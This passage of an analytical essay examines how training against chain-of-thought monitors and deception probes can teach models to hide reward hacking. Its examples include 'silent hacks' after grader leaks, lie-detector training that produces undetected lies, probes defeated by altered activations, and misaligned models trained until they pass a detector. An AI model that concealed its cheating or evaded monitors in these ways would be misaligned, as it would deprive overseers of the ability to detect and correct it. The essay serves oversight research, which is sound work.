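| Silent hacks | 112 | 459 | About 4 times as many |
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 | Up 26% |

On this reading, the model gave up very few of the hacks it admitted to and added many that it did not admit to. The exact numbers depend on the assumption, but the rise in these silent hacks mostly does not. Silent hacks could have become less common only if total hacks had fallen by more than 69%, but the signs of hacking went up.

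The drop in hack-related words is much larger than the drop in stated hacks. The model may have described its remaining stated hacks in milder language, and may also have written less about hacks it considered and rejected. A developer that tracked cheating by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter.

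Google also looked at a comparable run from after it had hidden the reasoning from the grader. Hack-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in silent hacks. Anwar and colleagues found that reasoning can become less informative when a model is trained on the task reward alone, so some of that rise might have happened without the penalty.

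The damage was also only partial, since the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end of the run. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, the monitor caught almost no hacks after training with a penalty. Google's run may have been too short to do as much damage, or its penalty may have depended less on the reasoning. Still, the run shows that the effect can appear in a developer's ordinary work as well as in an experiment designed to produce it.

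Google's and OpenAI's results may differ because their graders reacted to different things. Google penalized shortcuts, so a model that wrote about a shortcut risked a lower score. OpenAI's graders gave nearly the same scores whether or not they could see the reasoning. This fits Google DeepMind's distinction between rewards that conflict with candid reasoning and rewards that do not. The share of episodes exposed, the number that attracts most attention, is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Anthropic's 8% could be less harmful than OpenAI's 1.5% if Anthropic's graders ignored the reasoning, or much more harmful if they penalized models for what they admitted.

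### Measuring the pressure directly

A developer that discovers a leak would ideally measure how strongly the scores pushed the model to stop disclosing things. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method meant for such questions. It quantifies which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo's researchers say that arguments about how traits spread are currently mostly qualitative, which is certainly true of the argument over accidental grading.

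A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in how common a trait is = covariance between having the trait and being favoured by training

Suppose half of a model's attempts contain some disclosure, and one round of training makes those attempts 10% less common and the others 10% more common. The covariance is −0.05, and the share of attempts with the disclosure falls from 50% to 45%. In experiments on small language models, the equation tracked the spread of traits very well, including a trait that was correlated with good performance but was not part of the reward. A habit of leaving things out could spread in the same way if it tended to accompany something graders liked, even if no grader meant to reward it.

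OpenAI could in principle use this approach on its affected runs by checking whether attempts with worrying disclosures got lower scores than similar attempts without them. That would address the reviewer's scenario more directly than a general monitorability score does. OpenAI would still need to find enough of these disclosures, which would take a lot of searching at a rate of one attempt in 67,000. The experiments also showed that training cannot increase or decrease a trait that no attempt displays. If a model had stopped mentioning a goal altogether, removing the faulty grader would not be enough to bring the mentions back.

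### What an audit would have caught

It is better to find a leak before it affects a model. Redwood Research suggested that someone at Anthropic could have read 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. If a share f of episodes exposes the reasoning, the chance that n random samples include at least one such episode is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Fault | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
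|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | About 200 |
| Anthropic, earlier fault in Opus 4.6 | 0.01% at most | 1% at most | About 30,000 or more |

Someone who knew what to look for would almost certainly have found the largest fault by reading transcripts for an afternoon. Redwood points out that not knowing what to look for may have been part of the problem. Someone checking whether the graders were accurate could read 100 transcripts containing the model's reasoning and see nothing wrong.

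Random sampling is unlikely to catch the smallest fault, because no one will read 30,000 transcripts. But leaks of this kind usually come from how a particular task is set up, so checking at least one episode from every type of task makes more sense than sampling at random. This would catch a task that always passes the reasoning to its grader, however rarely the model attempts it. Redwood also recommends looking more closely at the parts of training that influence the model most, such as the end.

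Software can do most of this work. Redwood proposes taking a random attempt, changing only its reasoning, and scoring it again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the grader must be reading the reasoning. Like OpenAI's comparison of graders, this test will miss a grader that reacts only to rare disclosures, unless the changed reasoning happens to contain one. A tester could insert a confession to catch such a grader. It would be simpler to check whether the reasoning appears anywhere in the grader's input, and this would catch a leak even if the grader ignored it.

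Redwood estimated that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks in advance would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood was speculating about Anthropic's internal workings, and outsiders tend to underestimate how long such work takes. But even if it took ten times as long, it would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

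### Who is there to deter

The deterrence rationale assumes that someone would break the rule if they could benefit from it. Nobody seems to have benefited from these accidents or known about them at the time. Redwood guesses that many teams at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could have exposed the reasoning, and that no one was responsible for preventing it. Punishing the engineer who set up a faulty grader would achieve little, as would punishing the clerk in *Herring*. If anyone can be deterred, it is the managers who decide whether to assign someone to check, as Ginsburg argued about the sheriff.

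The precautions would have taken little effort, which suggests that those managers had little incentive to take them. Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring, and that protecting it was therefore not a top priority. A developer that was not planning to use its model's reasoning to show that the model is safe loses little when that reasoning becomes suspect. The exclusionary rule is limited in the same way when officers do not care about convictions.

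OpenAI relies more heavily on monitoring its models' reasoning, and it built the detection system that helps protect that reasoning. This is some evidence for Mowshowitz's view that a developer will protect a tool it needs, though two companies are a small sample and OpenAI built its system after several models had already been affected. It also fits Rubinstein's argument about prosecutors.

The companies faced little sanction beyond public criticism and some loss of trust. Customers were already using GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI disclosed the fault, and Anthropic's larger error went unnoticed through three models. The prosecution may lose its case when a court excludes evidence, but these developers kept the models that came out of the faulty training.

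A stronger sanction would make a developer discard an affected run and train the model again, but this looks like far more than deterrence requires. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a leak without precautions, and two person-weeks of work would prevent it. If leaks were always discovered, any penalty worth more than four person-weeks would justify the work. A frontier training run costs much more than that.

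The bigger problem is that not all leaks become public. The public knows about these because the companies reported them. Suppose a developer privately discovers a leak and thinks outsiders have a 10% chance of ever finding out. Reporting it means losing the training run, while staying silent carries a 10% chance of losing the run and also facing a scandal. Silence has the lower expected loss unless the scandal would do more than nine times as much damage as losing the run. The developer would also have a reason not to build a detection system, because it could truthfully deny knowing about leaks it never looked for.

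The aviation evidence supports the same conclusion, since pilots and controllers appear to report less when a report can be used against them. A developer that searches for leaks and publishes what it finds should not end up worse off than one that does not search. Redwood's reviews seem to follow this principle, since both criticise the company but also thank it for its openness. It would be better to penalise a developer for failing to run a basic check than for finding a leak, because managers fully control whether the check happens and have nothing to gain by hiding that it did.

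A developer can still have good reasons to retrain a model that are unrelated to deterrence. If tests show that the model's reasoning has become less candid, the developer has lost some of its ability to monitor that model and may pass the damage on to later ones. Google would have had this reason to retrain the model from its small run if it had intended to release that model. OpenAI's tests did not give it a comparable reason, although its evidence would have been stronger if it had repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, as it did for GPT-5.4 Instant.

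A milder consequence, closer to what courts do, would let the developer keep the model after a leak. The developer could not cite the model's innocent-looking reasoning as evidence that it is safe until tests by someone else supported that claim. This would matter only to developers that want to make such a claim, so it would probably have had little effect on Anthropic. It would also require an outsider with the authority to reject the evidence. Redwood and the evaluator METR have reviewed developers' safety evidence, but Redwood saw OpenAI's findings because OpenAI chose to share them.

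Managers may soon have less direct control over these mistakes. Redwood expects leaks to become more likely as developers hand over more engineering to AIs, because current AIs mainly try to do well in ways that someone might check and would probably overlook a fault like this. Since an AI agent that sets up a faulty grader has no career to protect, developers will have to depend even more on automatic checks, and on people who have a reason to make sure those checks run.

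## Training on probes and lie detectors

The accidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all exposed written reasoning to graders. Mowshowitz's ban also covers probes, which read a model's activations, while the industry's guidance leaves them out. A probe can work even if the model never writes down its plans. Like a chain of thought, though, it can stop being informative, because training changes a model's activations as well as its words.

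### How a probe's reading can enter the score

To fit a simple probe to answers labelled honest or deceptive, engineers run the model on each answer and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, h. They then fit a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that this formula matches the labels as well as possible:

probability of deception = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe flags an answer when this value exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers.

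Developers can train on a probe's reading in two main ways. The first is to add it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces by calculating how each of the model's weights affects it. That calculation runs back through the probe, so it gives exactly the changes to the activations that would lower the reading, whether or not the model's behaviour improves.

They can also subtract the reading from the score in reinforcement learning. The usual algorithms then change the model's weights in proportion to

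(attempt's score − average score) × (direction that makes the attempt's text more likely)

The probe affects only the first factor. Training therefore favours text that gets a low reading, but it does not directly push the model to produce the same text with different activations. Taufeeque and colleagues prove this in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), a study from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The proof is only partly reassuring, because the same algorithms don't compute gradients through a chain-of-thought monitor either, and OpenAI's agent still learned to cheat without mentioning it.

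### When lie detectors produced honesty

An earlier FAR.AI paper, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), tested whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or just better at lying. Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples in which a user asks a chatbot about something in its instructions. In one, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each example pairs a truthful answer with a deceptive one that the instructions directly contradict.

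The experiment simulates a company with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers don't notice lies and tend to prefer them to the truth, while expensive labellers recognise and reject them. The company pays for expensive labels on 5% of the examples and uses them to train a probe. It then runs the probe on the other examples and sends suspected lies to the expensive labellers.

Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers. They gave an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1, and used a standard formula to turn the points into choices. Under that formula, the simulated labellers prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time (the paper gives 5%, which doesn't match its formula). A model that could lie without detection would therefore score higher than an honest one.

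They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on these choices using two methods, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and a second model, trained to predict the labellers' choices, scores them. In DPO, the model learns only from the fixed pairs of answers and generates none of its own during training. The table compares three of the resulting models on the same 100 questions.

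| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the outcome changed abruptly. Once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were lies, and nearly all of them evaded the detector. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of accuracy.

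The average score for a lie doesn't explain why the model lied 93% of the time. Suppose the detector catches a share t of lies, and the model lies without regard to which kinds the detector misses. A lie then earns 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, points on average, which is more than the 1 point for the truth only when t is below a third. With t at 57%, a lie would earn about 0.3 points on average. The model must have learned to distinguish the kinds of lie that the detector missed from the kinds it caught.

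This explains why exploration matters. A model that tries many answers to the same question can find lies that the detector misses, while a model trained on fixed pairs has little chance to find them. It also means that the detector's overall accuracy doesn't fully show how safe it is to use in training, which was also true of the judges in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*. When Cundy and Gleave replaced the scoring model with one that had access to the true scores, GRPO generally produced even more lies at the same detector accuracy.

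The amount of lying also depended on how strongly training penalized drift from a reference model. GRPO subtracts β times a measure of how much the model's answers differ from the reference model's. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, around 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and lying fell toward zero as β increased. With a detector that caught about 91%, β mattered much less.

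The FAR.AI models answered without a chain of thought, so the experiment couldn't show whether the limit also made silent hacks more common, as it has when applied to written reasoning.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, avoiding training methods that encourage exploration, strictly limiting drift, and keeping another monitor out of training as a check. Developers of leading models would struggle to follow much of this advice because they rely on reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts. Cundy and Gleave note that modern training for reasoning models also uses ever smaller values of β, which loosens the limit on drift. They expect larger models to learn a detector's blind spots from fewer examples. However, probes also get more accurate as models grow. They found no clear trend between one and eight billion parameters,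 but that is weak evidence about models many times larger.

The detector was still of some use against the evasive models. Many lies from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the threshold used in training but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught these lies but caused more false alarms. A developer would need some other evidence of lying to know to lower the threshold.

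### Larger penalties, and probes that fail without any

*The Obfuscation Atlas* used reinforcement learning on programming tasks instead of simulated labellers. The model had to write a function and could see the test that would score it. The score also favoured short code, so the model could score highest by hard-coding the expected result instead of solving the problem. Training also applied a penalty based on a deception probe.

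Honest solutions became much more likely when Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened both the penalty and the limit on drift. With both strong enough, all four of their models solved the tasks honestly and passed as many tests as models trained with no incentive to cheat. This is a better result than OpenAI got by penalising written reasoning, though Taufeeque and colleagues' tasks were easy enough for the models to learn to solve properly.

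Penalties based on probes have had mixed results elsewhere. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of methods for preventing reward hacking, found that a probe with about 80% accuracy eliminated hacking in every run. It worked better than a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, although a minority of runs showed signs of evasion. Probe penalties failed to stop hacking in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, so using a probe evidently doesn't guarantee that a penalty will work.

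Taufeeque and colleagues also found that probes can fail even when models aren't trained against them. They trained models on the same tasks without a probe penalty, and the models learned to cheat. They then tested probes that had learned to recognise deception from other kinds of examples. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes' AUC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66.

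The models seem to have come to represent this form of cheating as honest. The share of their answers that called it acceptable rose from 10–40% before training to 45–65% afterwards. Their activations changed no more with a probe penalty than with ordinary training. A new probe trained on examples of this cheating still detected it perfectly.

A ban on training with probes would not have protected the general deception probes, just as a ban on grading reasoning doesn't stop ordinary training from making reasoning less informative. The new probe worked only because the researchers already had labelled examples of the cheating. Developers can get such examples for misbehaviour they know about, but they want a deception probe largely to detect misbehaviour they don't know about.

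The finding that penalties cause no extra drift may not hold everywhere. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe failed to flag, so no honest answer could earn a high score. When they gave the original and trained models identical text to process, about 30% of the evasion remained. Changes in wording could not explain that part, so the trained models' activations had changed in a way that defeated the probe.

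### Goodfire's use of probes as rewards

Goodfire, a company that builds tools for studying what happens inside models, has trained a model on probe readings without apparent damage to the probes. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which is meant to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model states confidently. The method uses four probes on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. The probes learned to imitate the judgments of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that searched the web and judged a large set of Gemma's claims and attempted corrections.

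Suppose Gemma writes that the composer Verdi was born in 1815. One probe marks the date as a claim to check, and another estimates the probability that it is false. If the estimate is high enough, the system prompts Gemma in a separate conversation to keep, retract or correct the claim. Gemma might retract it by expressing uncertainty about the year, or correct it to 1813. A third probe grades retractions and a fourth grades corrections. The system multiplies the grade by ratings of whether the reply is readable and on topic to get a score, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more common.

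During training, the two grading probes read activations from a copy of Gemma that was frozen before training began, as that copy processes the learning model's text. Changes in the learning model's own activations therefore cannot alone affect its score, and it can raise the score only by writing different text.

This arrangement arguably falls outside Mowshowitz's ban, which permits training on outputs. The frozen copy judges the learning model's output, but the developer reads the copy's activations instead of a written verdict. Goodfire's results are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a developer penalised a model for its own activations.

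Text can still fool a frozen copy of the model. Cundy and Gleave's detector read the original model, and their trained model learned to produce lies that the detector missed. The copy may also become less reliable as the model being trained improves, because it cannot detect errors in subjects it has not learned.

Goodfire's headline 58% reduction in hallucinations is for the trained model working together with the probes, which pick the best of 32 attempted corrections. About 10 percentage points came from the model itself making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which made later errors less common. The remaining 13 or so came from fixing or withdrawing individual claims. Untrained Gemma with the same probes and inserted corrections achieved roughly half of the full reduction. According to *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account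 on Goodfire's website, inserting corrections cut later errors by 24.9% even without training.

The reduction due to training is thus real but modest. The method's main attraction is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps of training, and they estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

They also looked for signs that the model had learned to score well on the probes without becoming more accurate. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so it was not avoiding errors by saying less. Gemini rated the trained model's answers better in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, so their quality had hardly changed. The grading probes also identified good corrections equally well on the frozen copy and the trained model. If the model had learned to disguise its activations,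 the probes should have done worse on the trained model.

These checks are weakened because Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results. A mistake that Gemini makes consistently could therefore have helped the model in training and gone unnoticed afterwards. Prasad and colleagues audited many labels by hand to reduce this risk. They conclude that the model learned to correct false claims more easily than to evade the probe, but acknowledge that more training could change that.

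Cundy and Gleave's FAR.AI experiment rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, whereas Goodfire's model could usually earn a good grade honestly, by giving the right fact or admitting that it was unsure. In Google DeepMind's terms, Goodfire's rewards were aligned. Goodfire's result gives some reason to trust probe rewards when a model can easily do what the developer wants, but much less when cheating earns more reward, as it does on tasks that reward an agent for skipping its tests.

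### Whether internals need a different rule from outputs

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda asks for evidence before anyone treats internals differently from outputs, because training on either rewards only a proxy for good behaviour. Nanda also thinks internal signals could reveal things that outputs cannot, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

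Training tends to find the easiest way to raise the score, so Nanda does not assume that a probe must resist every attempt to defeat it. The probe has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to score well, but if the model can also score well by behaving properly, defeating the probe only has to be harder than that. This distinction fits the contrast between Goodfire's results and those of Gupta and Jenner.

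Some uses of probes in training worry Nanda more than others. Retraining the probe every hundred steps, for example, would probably make the penalty more effective, but it might eventually produce a model that nobody can probe. If developers use a single frozen probe, they might still be able to train a new one afterwards. Nanda would worry less about using internals to improve a model's coding style than about using them to make it safe, because safety training involves the properties that auditors need to detect.

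Opponents answer that internal signals are the last check when behaviour looks good. In the discussion below Nanda's essay, one commenter pointed out that a developer who trains against bad outputs can still inspect the reasoning that led to them, and one who trains against bad reasoning can still inspect the activations. If a developer trains against the activations and the bad signs disappear, it has nothing further to inspect. The short post *goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the same concern about Goodfire's broader plan to use interpretability to guide training.

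The commenter also objected that companies will assume a useful technique doesn't cause obfuscation, and go ahead with it, unless someone shows that it does. When evidence is scarce, this favours the side without the burden of proof, as in *Leon*. Nanda replied that researchers could easily test for obfuscation even if the company selling the technique never did, and that forbidding the research would leave the question open. That is a good argument for doing the experiments, but it does not justify using the technique on leading models before the results are known.

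Nanda's other answer is that interpretability covers many techniques. If simple probes stop working, more complex ones may still work, and a probe for one concept may still work when a probe for another fails. A July 2026 reply to Mowshowitz's slogan argued more generally that developers may train on some measures of good behaviour as long as they keep others, uncorrelated with the first, for checking the result. On this view, training on a probe is dangerous mainly when a developer trains on every reliable monitor and has none left for that check.

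The July reply also argued that developers should prefer training on probes to training on chain-of-thought monitors. If a model learns to evade one probe, engineers can fit others on different layers or examples, but no monitor that reads the reasoning can recover a plan the model has stopped writing down. A damaged probe also takes less away from human auditors, who can read written reasoning directly but need a tool to read raw activations.

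This rule would allow useful experiments, but following it requires knowing which monitors fail together. Two monitors can miss the same cases from the start, or training against one can damage the other. Taufeeque and colleagues found that general deception probes failed together after ordinary training, including some that the researchers fitted afterwards. This suggests that keeping several probes in reserve may give less protection than their number implies. Researchers do not yet have good measurements of how strongly monitors' failures are correlated.

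*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) defends using interpretability in training only for a kind of AI that nobody has built. Byrnes accepts Yudkowsky's and Mowshowitz's argument as it applies to language models, and calls the straightforward version of such training "almost definitely a very bad idea". His counterexample is the human brain. People can feel distress because they believe a distant friend is suffering, even though they see and hear none of it. The brain therefore seems to have a reward system that reads some of its beliefs.

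Byrnes argues that people don't simply learn to stop believing that the friend is suffering, because the brain updates beliefs from prediction errors and desires from rewards. The reward system can therefore read a belief without directly altering it. In a language model, by contrast, the same training signal can change anything.

Even in a brain-like system, the separation would not remove the problem completely. In a correction added after publication, Byrnes wrote that if the system happens to try a deceptive plan that the detector misses, the reward will make that plan more common, even though the detector creates no pressure to invent one. Byrnes also thinks human compassion fails in similar ways, since people sometimes learn to avoid situations that would trigger it.

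Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which achieves part of this separation because the rewards cannot change the activations that the probe reads. But training can still change the learning model's own beliefs, and the frozen copy's activations can reflect those beliefs only through what the learning model writes.

### Monitors already in use

When Nanda wrote, it was reasonable to doubt that a ban on using model internals in training would protect anything important. Nanda described Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports as experimental, and did not trust any existing lie detector. If auditors don't rely on a signal, a developer loses little if training on it makes it unreliable.

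By December 2026 that argument had become weaker. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. The team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey said this work had become more urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning.

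Anthropic had described one such tool in May. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), uses two models that start as copies of the one under study. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct it from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards them for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases where the model internally registered that it was being tested but did not mention it, which a monitor reading only the reasoning would have missed.

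This training changes the tool but not the model under study, so it does not push the model to evade the tool. The descriptions can still be inaccurate, because the training rewards reconstruction without directly checking whether a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings by other methods.

Goodfire has also used probes without training on them. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports that three leading open models hacked the reward in 50% to 96% of attempts on common tests of AI agents. Goodfire's probes caught hacks that chain-of-thought monitors missed. The company suggests using the probes to pause runs in which a hack is under way and to find and fix tasks that encourage hacking. The milder version of the training ban would allow both uses.

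These monitors become more valuable as written reasoning becomes less informative, so damaging them in training would do more harm now than when Nanda wrote. They may also currently be too unreliable to train on. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the model learned to evade only the detectors that missed a substantial share of lies, and Anthropic does not yet trust its own monitors to work alone.

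## Rules between a total ban and free use

When a monitor catches an agent planning to skip its tests, a developer that won't penalise the agent for writing down the plan can still respond in other ways. Mowshowitz would forbid nearly all of these responses, while the industry's guidance allows most. The responses differ in how strongly they favour a model that hides what it does.

### How much pressure each response applies

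| Response to an alert | What the developer does | How concealment could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Studies the transcript and leaves training alone | Training doesn't favour it |
| Repairing the task | Stops test-skipping from earning points | Loopholes that the model never mentions stay open |
| Discarding a run | Throws away the trained model and starts again | A model that hides its cheating survives |
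| Choosing among runs | Trains several models and keeps the one with the fewest alerts | The best-hidden cheating may win |
| Filtering data | Removes flagged attempts before the model learns from them | The model still learns from hacks that the monitor missed |
| Scoring attempts | Takes points off flagged attempts | A silent hack earns more than a stated one |

The order is approximate, because the pressure from a mild response can add up if a developer repeats it often enough. Keeping one run out of N supplies at most log₂ N bits of selection, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so keeping one run out of eight supplies at most three bits.

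Keeping the cleanest of a few trained models is very unlikely to select one that hides its cheating. Suppose one run in a million would produce a model that cheats and never mentions it. A developer that trains eight models and keeps the cleanest has at most an eight-in-a-million chance of getting such a model, because one of the eight runs has to produce it first. Scoring does not have this limit, and in the crude model of training used earlier, a penalty raised silent hacks from one per million honest attempts to one for every honest attempt in about 24 rounds.

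But the limit applies to a single choice. If the developer trains eight variations of the winner, keeps the best, and does this ten times in all, it has applied up to 30 bits of selection. In principle, that is enough to make a one-in-a-billion property common.

Filtering acts on individual attempts, so a million yes-or-no verdicts can supply up to a million bits of information to training, even though filtering punishes nothing. In a list of possible responses to a detected hack, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* warns that filtering will probably miss the subtler hacks as models get smarter, and the model would go on learning from those.

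### Repaired tasks and inherited reasoning

Repairing a task after an alert is derivative use, since the monitor's verdict never enters the score but leads to a change in it. Unlike a penalty, a repair removes the reward for skipping the tests whether or not the agent mentions skipping them, so the agent can't recover the reward by keeping quiet.

Repairing loopholes can still mislead the developer. Suppose 100 training tasks have loopholes, and the agent announces its hack on 90 of them and stays silent on the other ten. Engineers repair the 90. Hacking falls by 90% and the alerts stop, but the monitor misses every remaining hack. Training now reinforces only silent hacks, and the habit might spread to other tasks, although OpenAI's researchers had found no evidence of this when they repaired their own loopholes.

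Engineers can reduce the problem by closing a whole class of loopholes at once. If a transcript shows that an agent can skip tests by editing the settings, engineers can lock the settings file in every task, including those where the agent did not confess. That would probably close some of the ten silent loopholes too. A routine check of the files might have led to the same repair, in which case a judge would call it inevitable discovery.

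Banning repairs would give up one of the most useful responses to an alert while providing little protection. The case for a ban would be stronger if software patched each task within minutes of an alert, because only undisclosed hacks would then earn rewards for long.

Training a new model on an older model's reasoning deserves more suspicion. Redwood worried that this could pass on a habit of leaving things out of the reasoning, and filtering the older transcripts could make the problem worse. Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts, of which 880 are honest, 100 contain stated hacks and 20 contain silent ones. If the developer removes every transcript flagged by a monitor that catches 95% of stated hacks and 10% of silent ones, five stated hacks and 18 silent ones remain. Hacks fall from 12% of the transcripts to about 2.5%, but the share of hacks that are silent rises from 17% to 78%.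 A model trained on the remaining transcripts would probably cheat much less, but would seldom mention it when it did.

Filtering may not even reduce cheating. The same essay cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model trained on filtered transcripts still cheated, possibly because text that looks innocent can pass on the tendency. Training on text written by other models calls for care even without a filter, because OpenAI found that such text can increase a model's control over its reasoning.

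A comment below the essay suggests that imitation training may have changed how OpenAI's o3 reasons. As part of their safety training, such models learn to imitate reasoning that another copy wrote after being told to think about OpenAI's safety rules. The commenter had seen versions of o3 from before its safety training, and their reasoning didn't repeat odd words to the same extreme degree as the finished model's. The commenter accepted that this doesn't prove imitation caused the change. The essay tentatively classes the method as safe, partly because the reasoning and the answer are supposed to follow the same rules.

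The ban should also cover training a new model on an older model's reasoning when a monitor's verdict shaped that reasoning. Otherwise the new model's reasoning may be less candid, even if nothing went wrong in its own training. Developers would need to record where their training transcripts came from and which graders or filters had acted on them. They would also need to test the new model, since it may have inherited a habit that nobody noticed in the old one and that the records don't show.

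### Discarding a model or training it to pass

Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) explains why rejecting a bad model can be safer than training it until it looks good. MacDermott compares two people who want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster offering the money to anyone who can translate the sentence, and a passer-by who speaks no French gets the translation from ChatGPT. Alice and Bob use the same test, but Bob's poster gives people who don't speak French a reason to find another way to pass it.

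We can calculate the same difference for models. Suppose half the models a developer produces are misaligned, meaning they have aims the developer did not intend. A detector passes 10% of misaligned models and 95% of aligned ones. The developer can discard the models that fail or train them against the detector. Suppose this training aligns four in five misaligned models but teaches the rest to pass as often as aligned models do.

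| For every 1,000 candidate models | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard those that fail | 50 | 475 | 9.5% |
| Train against the detector | 95 | 855 | 10% |

The two policies leave almost the same risk, but after training the detector no longer distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones. The developer can't use it to find the 10% that are still misaligned, or even to estimate that share, because 95% of models would pass whether training had cured all the misaligned ones or none. Training would leave less risk than discarding only if it cured more than about 81% of the misaligned models, and the developer would need other evidence to know that it had.

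Discarding models is expensive because the developer has to train more models than it keeps, about 1.9 for each one kept in this example. In MacDermott's own example, 90% of candidates are misaligned, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Half of the models that pass are then aligned, but the developer trains between five and six models for each one that passes. A company can afford this much more easily for a short final stage of training than for a whole frontier model. Discarding also does little if aligned models are rare and the detector is weak. MacDermott calculates that if 1% of candidates are aligned and they pass only twice as often as the others, 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

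One commenter objected that attempts to train an aligned model probably succeed or fail together. This matters when a developer keeps repeating a single method. If the method always produces misaligned models and each has a 10% chance of passing, the developer is more likely than not to get a pass within seven attempts, and that model will be misaligned. Repeated failures would be strong evidence against the method, so a developer should limit its retries and report how many models it discarded.

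*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already include many rough measures of alignment. It concludes that some measures do more good in training and others do more good when held out of it. MacDermott's calculation still holds, since it can start from whatever mixture of models ordinary training produces, but the reply makes it harder to treat every use of such a measure in training as a mistake.

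### Committing to use less of a signal

Economists have studied a similar problem. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight a decision-maker should give to data that people can manipulate. One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites by what it can read on them. Sites differ in their true quality and in how skilled their owners are at gaming the ranking. In the model,

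what the engine sees = true quality + m × β × gaming ability

Here m measures how easy manipulation is, and β is the weight on the signal observed by the engine. A site's score is β times that signal plus a constant, chosen to bring the score as close as possible to the site's true quality. A higher β uses more of the information in the signal but also gives owners more reason to game it. The engine can't simply subtract the effect of gaming, because it can't identify which owners are good at it.

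Frankel and Kartik work through a case where m is 1 and where quality and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. The errors below follow from their formula, scaled so that ignoring the data gives an error of 1.

| Weight β | How the engine might arrive at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It ignores the data | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | It commits in advance to the best weight | 0.29 |
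| 0.68 | It keeps readjusting until the weight suits the data it produces | 0.32 |
| 1 | It assumes that nobody games the ranking | 1.00 |

Treating the data as completely reliable is as bad as ignoring it. The engine does best when it gives the data slightly less weight than the evidence seems to justify. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 adds almost no error in interpreting the existing data, and owners game the ranking less, which improves the data.

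The engine has to commit to a weight of 0.59 because owners will then game less, and the new data will make 0.74 look like the better choice. A developer under a training ban faces the same temptation. Its monitor works well, so keeping it out of training seems wasteful, but the monitor may work well only because it has been kept out.

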